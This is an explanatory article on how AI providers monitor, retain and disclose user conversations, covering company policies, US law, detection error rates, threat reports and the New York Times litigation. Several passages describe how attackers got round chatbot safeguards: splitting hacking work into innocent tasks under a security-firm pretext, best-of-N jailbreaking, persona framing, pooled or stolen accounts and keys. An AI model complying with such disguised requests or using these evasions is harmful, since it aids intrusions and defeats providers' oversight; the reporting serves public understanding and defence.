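# Should AI providers monitor, retain and report user conversations to catch misuse?

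## What happens to a chatbot conversation after it is sent

When someone sends a message to an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, it travels to the provider's servers, where a model writes the reply. The provider can then scan the exchange, keep it, or share it with others. Providers do all three to some extent. They look for signs that a user is planning violence, running a scam or breaking into a computer network. They close accounts, and in some cases they contact the police. Companies, privacy scholars, child-safety groups and governments disagree about how much of this providers should do.

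In an invented case, a man with an ordinary ChatGPT account types, "My brother emptied our mother's savings. I'm going to kill him." He may be venting or he may mean it, and a reader can't tell which from those two sentences alone.

### The message inside OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described its procedure in a post of 28 April 2026, *Our commitment to community safety*. The model answers first, and OpenAI trains it to refuse to help plan violence but still discuss violence as news, history or fiction.

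Automated systems also examine what users write and how their accounts behave. OpenAI lists several tools, which would treat the man's message very differently. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files, so it can catch a known image but not a newly typed sentence. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, and one containing the word "kill" would flag this message along with every question about killing weeds. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as threats, usually by giving it a score. A reasoning model works through the text before reaching a judgement, and could identify the stolen savings as the man's grievance. OpenAI does not disclose in the post which combination of signals triggers a flag, or how many flags are mistaken.

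If the systems flag the conversation, trained staff review it alongside the surrounding exchange and the account's activity over time because, as OpenAI concedes, automated tools can miss intent and nuance. A reviewer would probably dismiss the flag if the man had spent the previous half hour asking how to report the financial abuse of an elderly parent. The reviewer would assess the same sentence differently if he had asked the day before when his brother's shift ends and whether neighbours would hear a shot.

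The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or send the case up for closer review. For a serious breach, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI will then review its decision. Most enforcement goes no further than the company and the user. Bans are common. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, reported closing 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers violations of any of its terms, not just those involving violence.

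A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental-health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company calls the criteria flexible, since a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. The man has named only a target, so his case would depend on how the investigators judged the rest of the conversation. The post does not include the structured criteria, so an outsider cannot work out in advance which conversations OpenAI would refer to the police.

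### Four things that can happen to it

Monitoring means automatically scanning the man's message and his account's behaviour for signs of misuse, whether or not a person later reads the message. Retention means keeping the message, or data derived from it such as a safety score, after ChatGPT has replied. Referral means OpenAI itself choosing to pass the conversation to the police or another authority.

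Compelled disclosure starts with a legal demand to the provider. If a detective investigating an assault on the brother obtains a warrant for the account, OpenAI has to hand over what the warrant covers, even if no classifier detected the threat.

Monitoring, retention and reporting are separate practices. A system can scan a message and then discard it, and a company could store years of chats for its users' convenience without scanning them. So a person might want OpenAI to look for threats but object to it storing their conversations. Another might accept both but not want a private company deciding when police go to someone's door.

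Monitoring, retention and reporting also depend on one another. OpenAI cannot refer a threat it has not noticed or hand over a conversation it has deleted. Some monitoring also requires retention, because a scanner that discards each message after the model answers cannot connect Tuesday's question about the brother's shift with Wednesday's threat.

### Who may read a flagged chat

Theodore Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and interfaces of five large consumer services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) and found that every provider reserves the right to have people read chats, though the conditions vary.

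Anthropic tells users of its consumer plans that by default its employees cannot open their conversations unless the user has agreed to share the data along with feedback, or staff need to review it to enforce the Usage Policy. For enforcement reviews, only designated members of the Trust & Safety team may look at conversations, and only as far as their evaluation requires. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company may also use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models and for safety research.

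Human reviewers see a subset of Gemini chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it, which the company last updated in October. They read some chats to rate Gemini's answers and suggest better ones, and some to deal with violations of Google's terms. As long as they don't send feedback, users can keep future chats out of the first kind of review by switching off a setting called Keep activity or by using a temporary chat. They cannot opt out of the second kind, because even with the setting off, Google uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, so a contractor who read a threat would not see whose account it came from.

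According to Microsoft's documentation, when businesses build their own chatbots on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, Microsoft does the monitoring and does not make the prompts available to OpenAI. Classifiers grade prompts and replies for harmful content. A second layer scores patterns of use, such as how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether repeated attempts to get round the model's safeguards suggest intent. Another AI model then reviews a sample of what these layers flag, and the monitoring system does not store what that model reads. Microsoft employees review flagged content when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. They work from secured machines and need a manager's approval for access.

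If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the business that is its customer. The business can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. If the man had typed his threat into an insurer's chatbot on Azure, for example, the insurer would have received the email.

The policies differ much more on what happens after that. OpenAI publishes a threshold for referring chats to the police, though the wording is loose. Google's passages on human review give no such threshold, and Microsoft's abuse-monitoring documentation does not mention police referral.

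### What businesses can negotiate

Large customers can obtain terms that consumers cannot. On Azure, a business can apply to stop Microsoft from storing its prompts for abuse monitoring and from having people review them. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. Automated scanning may continue, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

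OpenAI offers a similar arrangement, called zero data retention, to eligible customers of its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company does not keep prompts or replies after processing a request, and that its staff cannot read them. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are the exception, because the law requires providers to report such material. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that these controls do not cover consumer accounts, paid or free.

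In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies for its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Until then, some of its business customers had used every available model without retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through, and each looks like a single failed attempt when viewed alone.

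In exchange, Anthropic lets some customers see when its staff access their retained data. By default, nobody at the company can read this data. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Under Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, eligible API customers receive these log entries within two business days. Each entry names the team and the reason for access, but not the employee. Automated scanning is not logged, so an empty log means only that no person opened the data. Consumers cannot get the log.

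OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches have since become more similar. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related conversations. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys the customer holds, and OpenAI would receive only the type and severity of a suspected misuse. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* described a phased plan to let businesses keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, with a zero-retention option for eligible customers in the meantime. Real-time classifiers still run on all of that traffic.

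Google (2026) promises customers of Workspace, its suite for businesses, schools and public bodies, that nobody will review their content to train AI models outside their organisation without permission. Because this promise concerns training, it does not settle whether staff may read a business chat when they suspect abuse.

Who could act on the man's message therefore depends on where he typed it. If he used a consumer account, a reviewer at the provider could see it. If he used a company's chatbot under OpenAI's planned system, OpenAI would receive only a category label that didn't mention his brother, and the company running the chatbot would decide whether to read further or call the police.

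### The legal starting point in the United States

The main federal statute is the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. It limits when the providers it covers may disclose the contents of communications to outsiders. It generally requires the government to get a warrant to compel disclosure, but lets providers disclose contents to the authorities voluntarily in an emergency. It does not stop a provider's own reviewers from reading what is on its servers.

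OpenAI (2026) follows the same pattern in its policy on government requests. It requires a warrant or equivalent for the content of chats, and at least a subpoena or court order for other account data. It may make an exception if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it, but the policy's exception does not oblige it to contact anyone. The exception also covers suicidal users, whereas OpenAI's referral threshold covers only harm to others.

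This assumes that the Act applies to chatbots, which is less obvious than it sounds because the Act protects electronic communications and the man was writing to a machine. Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does apply. Her text comes from a guest lecture for a Harvard Law School course on 31 March 2026.

Pfefferkorn argues by analogy with websites. For more than 20 years, American courts have accepted that the traffic between a browser and a website's server consists of electronic communications, even though the server is only a computer. They have also treated search queries and text typed into web forms as "contents". A prompt is much like a search query, and the model's reply also qualifies because contents include any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. Pfefferkorn also draws on two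 surveillance-law specialists, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a communication need not involve a second person. If that is right, an AI company must be at least one of the two kinds of provider that the Act regulates: an electronic communication service, which carries messages, or a remote computing service, which stores or processes data for the public. She concludes that the police should get a warrant in either case.

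The federal government has acted as if it agreed. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, and the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts from the chatbot's developer, xAI. Pfefferkorn is cautious about treating this as proof, because the agent may have reused a template written for email, and the xAI warrant is under seal, so the public doesn't know which law it cites.

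When Pfefferkorn spoke, courts had not yet applied the Act's definitions to AI companies. In the affidavit, the agent cited the provisions for both kinds of provider without choosing between them. The distinction could matter because the Act's text lets the government obtain some contents from a remote computing service with less than a warrant. Technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant anyway since *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling on email. OpenAI does so explicitly, while xAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn notes, is more ambiguous. She also expected years of litigation over warrants requiring a company to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt.

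Her argument would affect more than the warrant rule. If the Act did not cover chats, it would not limit providers from volunteering them either. OpenAI could then give the man's message to the police without an emergency, subject to its own promises and any other privacy law that applied.

### The dispute

Providers defend monitoring by saying they cannot stop misuse they cannot see. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Together, these questions may point to a cyberattack. Anthropic argues for keeping the data as well as scanning it. In a risk report that Axios quoted, the company called its 30-day retention rule essential against attacks spread over many requests, though it predicted that the rule would be unpopular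 and could lose it business.

Critics note that people write to chatbots as they would in a diary, or talk to them as they would to a doctor. The man may have typed his sentence to ChatGPT because he thought no one else would see it. Christakis describes people confiding symptoms, legal strategies and acute distress to systems that feel private but have no duty of confidentiality comparable to a professional's. He argues that when people are unsure who can read a chat, some avoid the uses that would help them most, while others reveal too much because they wrongly assume it is private. Reading the policies may not resolve their uncertainty. A team led by Jennifer King reviewed 28 documents from six American developers and found essential information missing, according to Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*.

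Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with strict limits on storage, minimal human review, and encryption that would constrain the company's own staff. He does not ask providers to give up safety monitoring.

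## Does scanning conversations prevent misuse?

The case for monitoring depends on four claims: that misuse shows in what people type or how they use their accounts; that detectors can find it without flagging too many harmless users; that closing the misusers' accounts, or warning someone, then prevents harm; and that nothing less intrusive for everyone else would work as well. All four must be true of the same kind of misuse, and they are more plausible for an organised scam than for a man who types a threat against his brother.

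### What misusers give away

Some people who misuse AI don't hide what they are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia. Its workers used ChatGPT to advertise a fake dating service to Indonesian men and to write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. A few gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

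OpenAI also banned a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included fake social media accounts complaining about the cost of living, and emails to politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

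The user also pasted in other reports, which described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but its investigators found one of the campaign's unusual hashtags on public websites, mostly on posts that almost nobody had seen.

Anthropic's best-known case is harder to check. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated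 that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though some of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work.

Scanning can miss misuse when hackers disguise their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) quotes a prompt from hackers who told Gemini that it was an expert in router security and that they were auditing a device for flaws. An honest researcher could have typed the same words. A North Korean group was easier to spot because it sent thousands of repetitive prompts analysing known vulnerabilities, a pattern that was more revealing than any single message.

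Security researchers criticized Anthropic's November 2025 report for containing no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other defenders use to search their networks for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much out of models that frustrate everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun was not neutral, since Meta released open-weight models, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these stories. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) points out that Anthropic's latest threat report also accuses rival Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying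 its models.

Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), partly answers the critics. It includes indicators of compromise for several cases. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The operators broke into companies that run hotel WiFi and redirected guests to servers set up to deliver malware. When security software detected their tools, AI agents rewrote the code until it evaded detection. Microsoft had described the same hotel WiFi technique in July 2026. That supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but its account of what Claude contributed still rests on logs that only Anthropic holds.

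The reports show that some serious misusers reveal themselves. They don't show what share do, because they include only users who attracted attention. Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse.

### A detector for one user in a million

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 900 million users, 900 of whom are planning serious violence. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would find 810 dangerous users, but it would also flag about 900,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

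Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, which leaves 729 dangerous people and about 9,000 harmless ones. Around 12 in every 13 people still flagged would be harmless, and the process would have missed 171 dangerous users.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before scanning, the odds that a given user is dangerous are about one to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by 900, because the detector is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (0.9 ÷ 0.001). A reviewer's agreement multiplies them by another 90 (0.9 ÷ 0.01). Together, the two steps raise the odds 81,000-fold, but only to about 81 to 1,000.

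The second multiplication assumes that reviewers dismiss the detector's mistakes as reliably as the 1% figure implies, which may not be true. A novelist's murder scene that fools a classifier because it reads like a plan may also fool a reviewer. If such shared errors led reviewers to keep 10% of the false flags, about 90,000 harmless people would remain suspects, and only about one suspect in 125 would be dangerous. Looking at the rest of the account helps because it gives the reviewer evidence that the detector may not have used.

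| Illustrative case | Real misusers left after review | Harmless users left after review | Share who are real misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user in a million; reviewers keep 1% of false flags | 729 | about 9,000 | 7.5% |
| One user in a million; reviewers keep 10% of false flags | 729 | about 90,000 | 0.8% |
| One user in a thousand; reviewers keep 1% of false flags | 729,000 | about 9,000 | 98.8% |

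The last row shows how much accuracy depends on the base rate. If one user in a thousand were running scams, the same detector and reviewers would be right almost every time. So a system could be good enough for closing scammers' accounts and still be a poor basis for sending police to someone's home. A mistaken visit from armed officers also can't be undone, whereas a user can appeal a mistaken ban.

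Real error rates are hard to find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the closest published figure. It tested classifiers that block dangerous answers and found that they raised the share of refused requests on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is almost four times the false-flag rate in the example, but the two aren't equivalent, because some of those refusals may have been correct and a refusal doesn't make the user a suspect.

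A flagged account is more likely to be dangerous if investigators start from existing leads instead of scanning everyone. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public information among the team's sources of leads, alongside its own detection tools. If a partner supplied a list of 100 accounts, ten of them dangerous, the detector from the example would flag nine of the ten and probably none of the other 90. Targeted investigation also exposes far fewer people to scrutiny than scanning everyone, but it can only catch misuse that somebody already suspects.

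### What happens after a ban

ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi. According to the user's reports, teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of open-weight models, on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, but anyone with suitable hardware can run such models without a provider seeing the conversations.

Displacement is already a problem in cybersecurity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that NCSC officials said attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said the safeguards on older open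 models such as DeepSeek's were easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker can open a new session and try again. Gizmodo reported that one group tracked by Google ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, which leaves less of a trail than using a commercial chatbot.

Attackers who want to use a commercial model can also get around a ban. An ordinary user can open another account, as the attacker in the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did. Professionals automate the process. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group testing a script that registers premium accounts, bypasses text-message verification and immediately cancels the subscription. Another group used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so losing one matters little and no single account shows the full pattern of activity.

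Some attackers steal access. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist's software rotated between the keys and mixed its requests with those of the rightful owners. Stolen keys undermine both detection and enforcement, because the suspicious traffic appears under an innocent customer's name.

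Still, the trouble attackers take to steal keys suggests that they find free models less useful. Anthropic describes one criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Xanthorox, a hacking tool sold to criminals as private and self-hosted, actually ran on commercial models, including Gemini. When a provider cuts off such a tool, it inconveniences all of the tool's customers at once.

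An investigation can also help people outside the company. Anthropic told victims and authorities about several of the intrusions in its September report, and those warnings remain useful even if the attacker switches to another model. But providers can do this kind of work without reading chats. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown software flaw in a mass attack. Its analysts concluded from the style of the attackers' code, which included an invented severity score, that an AI model had helped write it, though probably not Gemini. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

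Bans are therefore probably most effective against people who act on impulse, lack technical skill or need the strongest models, and least effective against patient, well-funded groups. The number of closed accounts doesn't show how much harm bans prevent, because it includes both misusers who gave up and those who soon returned.

People who run models at home to protect their privacy avoid monitoring in the same way as attackers. Advocates of open models regard local AI as private by design because a conversation that never leaves a laptop can't be read by a contractor, leaked from a company's servers or demanded from a provider by a court. A patient asking about a diagnosis needs to trust only the device. The same privacy prevents providers from detecting misuse. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues list local use among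 the distinctive properties of open models, along with poor monitoring and the developer's inability to withdraw access. They argue that critics should ask how much risk an open model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. The added risk may be very small for an old model that explains well-known hacking methods, but it could be much larger for a model that finds new flaws by itself.

### Ways to intrude less

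Ordinary security work is the least intrusive remedy for much of today's hacking, because it doesn't require reading anyone's chats. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the automated frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect on the victim's own network, although the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier. But many organisations don't patch their servers in time, and patching can't protect the man's brother.

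Another option is to control who can use a model and what they can do with it. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes this approach, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely. The developer can then withhold a dangerous capability, limit the rate of use or cut someone off. Structured access makes monitoring possible, because the traffic passes through the developer's servers, but it can also reduce the need for monitoring. For example, a developer has less reason to watch for people asking a model to design a pathogen if the model cannot do it.

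Such limits also hurt legitimate users. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). Blocking all questions about software flaws, for example, would hinder some attackers but also many defenders. They argue that restricting capabilities is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be narrow. Advanced hacking and biology tools come much closer to meeting these conditions than general conversation does.

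Anthropic now divides access in roughly this way. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's September report on misuse, which covers earlier versions, includes only one case involving a model of either class, an attempt to copy the model. This is encouraging, though the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

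In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose checking identities further up the supply chain. The US government would require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify their customers, as banks do. The aim is to show governments who is developing the most powerful models and to close loopholes in export controls. The scheme would not cover someone chatting with an AI model on a phone or running a small model at home.

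Criminals can get around identity checks by stealing identities. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model also ran fake verification pages for other services. Victims completed a genuine identity check through these pages while the criminal captured the verified session. A chatbot provider that demanded passports would create the same opportunity, and it would also link users' legal names to their conversations, including confessions and medical questions.

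People seem to hold back when they think someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. Views fell abruptly, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. In an experiment for *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants of government monitoring and then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American airstrikes. The reminder made some of those who believed they held a minority view less willing to comment. Both studies concern government surveillance, and neither involves chatbots. Scanning by a company may worry people less, or it may worry them more because of what they tell chatbots.

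China requires AI providers to identify users and scan their conversations. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023 and cover generated text, require providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish through the service, and to review inputs and outputs by technical or manual means. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. The measures forbid providers to unlawfully retain or share inputs that identify users, but the state also decides which retention and sharing is lawful.

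Much of this system resembles what American companies use: classifiers, human reviewers, account bans and reports. But reporting is compulsory even without an imminent risk to anyone's life, and political speech can count as misuse. According to material that OpenAI's Chinese user pasted into ChatGPT, officers had arrested and interrogated a young woman on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Under such rules, more accurate detection would make it easier for the authorities to find people like her.

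Confidential processing prevents the provider from reading conversations. The chatbot runs inside sealed hardware that keeps its memory encrypted. Before sending a message, the user's phone checks cryptographic proof of which software the hardware is running, then encrypts the message so that only that hardware can decrypt it. In 2025, Meta described such a system, Private Processing, for AI features such as summarising WhatsApp messages. In May 2026, it announced a confidential mode for AI chats in WhatsApp.

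Such a system still offers some protection. The model can refuse, and a classifier inside the hardware can block an answer. The provider may also see that an account is sending an unusual number of requests, if the design reveals request counts. But no employee can read a flagged chat to judge whether the man meant what he typed about his brother, and nobody can refer it to the police. Designers could let the hardware send an alert, as OpenAI plans to do for businesses with its category labels, but users would then have to trust whoever decides what triggers it. Without an alert, a confidential ChatGPT could still have refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but OpenAI would not have seen the progress report that arrived two weeks later.

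## How long chats are kept, and who can obtain them

How long a chat is kept depends on the provider, the user's settings and whether a safety system flagged the conversation. Most of the periods for OpenAI and Anthropic come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data*. The figures for Google and Microsoft are the defaults in their consumer services, except where the table mentions their cloud platforms.

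| Provider | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged chats | Business accounts exempt from storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it | API customers with zero data retention |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days in back-end storage, or 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Eligible customers with zero data retention |
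| Google | 18 months | Up to 72 hours for temporary chats | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat | Approved cloud customers |
| Microsoft | 18 months in Copilot | Copilot users can delete chats earlier | Up to 30 days on Azure | Approved Azure customers |

Exceptions to deletion rules matter most to users a provider suspects of misuse. OpenAI may keep deleted and even temporary chats if it has banned the account, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

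Providers need records to investigate misuse and correct mistakes, as well as to spot patterns across conversations. An investigator who discovers in March that an account belongs to a scam ring may need January's chats to find the victims. If OpenAI banned the man who threatened his brother and deleted his conversation the same day, whoever heard his appeal could not check the original reviewer's verdict against what he wrote.

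These reasons support keeping flagged chats for months, but unflagged ones only briefly. They also don't justify some of the rules well. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for two years and its safety score for seven, so it could hold a score for up to five years without the conversation that produced it. If the flag was a false positive, the conversation that would clear the user would be deleted before the score.

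### Can a company keep chats for safety alone?

Anthropic lets users opt out of having their chats used for training. But it can still use flagged chats for its safety work, according to the policy text quoted in *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. So if a classifier flags a novelist's murder scene, the company can use that chat for safety work even if the novelist has opted out.

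People outside the company are a bigger problem, because its stated purposes don't bind them. In the United States, a government agency can ask a provider to preserve a user's data for 90 days while the agency seeks authority to obtain it. Anthropic notes that such a request doesn't itself oblige the company to disclose anything. But as Christakis points out, it can mean that a chat survives after the user deletes it. Private litigants can also get chats preserved, on a much larger scale.

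### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles without permission to build their AI models. Other news organisations brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's records to see whether it reproduced their work or helped people get round their paywalls.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including chats users had deleted. It also covered most API traffic. Enterprise and education accounts were exempt, and OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers with zero data retention.

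OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. After that, it still held a limited set of data dating from April to September, which it said only a small legal and security team could open. So people who deleted a chat that summer, expecting it to be erased within 30 days, could not be sure that it had been.

The publishers also wanted to read chats. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 20 million, a random sample OpenAI had drawn from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers refused, and in November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

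OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant to it. OpenAI said the publishers had conceded the figure, which Judge Wang disputed. She also considered the other chats potentially relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. That is plausible, since chats selected because they quote newspapers can't show how people normally use ChatGPT.

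Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied Judge Wang on users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties could use the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that deferential test, he didn't have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance himself. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since complied.

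Two months later, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and recently discovered. The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together, the two orders cover 108 million conversations, nearly all by people with no part in the lawsuit.

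The publishers also accuse OpenAI of keeping too little. In January they were already seeking deleted chats and sanctions (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). In July they filed a motion alleging that OpenAI had deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). One of their lawyers said the company should be punished for "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). These are allegations, but they show the bind a provider is in once it is sued, because the deletion it promised its users may look to its opponent like destroying evidence.

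In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, the central copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What removing names protects

Before handing over the 20 million chats, OpenAI ran them through a process meant to remove names, passwords and other identifying information. This keeps a lawyer skimming a conversation from immediately learning who wrote it, and makes it harder to search for a particular person. But the events described in a chat can still identify the writer to people who know them. If a man wrote about a brother who emptied their mother's savings, his sister would recognise the message.

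Software can also link anonymous chats to the people who wrote them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real chats whose writers they could track through account names or technical data. They gave a program older chats from known users and had it match newer, anonymous chats to those users. It correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the users of a general chatbot, and for 50 to 75% of a small group of programmers. At these match rates, it also falsely identified up to 10% of the users whose earlier chats it had never been given. Rewriting the chats to hide the users' writing style barely reduced the program's ability to identify them.

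The publishers' lawyers don't have ChatGPT users' earlier conversations to match against, but they could use the web. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent with internet access identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how much removing names helps against such agents, using 822 artificial interviews based on real people with a public presence online. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that agents could already identify. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

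That figure is for people who were already easy to find. Wen and Li could verify matches for 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 real, anonymised interviews about work. Most people in the ChatGPT logs are probably harder to identify than a well-known scientist describing her research. But the sample is so large that a success rate of one in a thousand would reveal who wrote 20,000 conversations.

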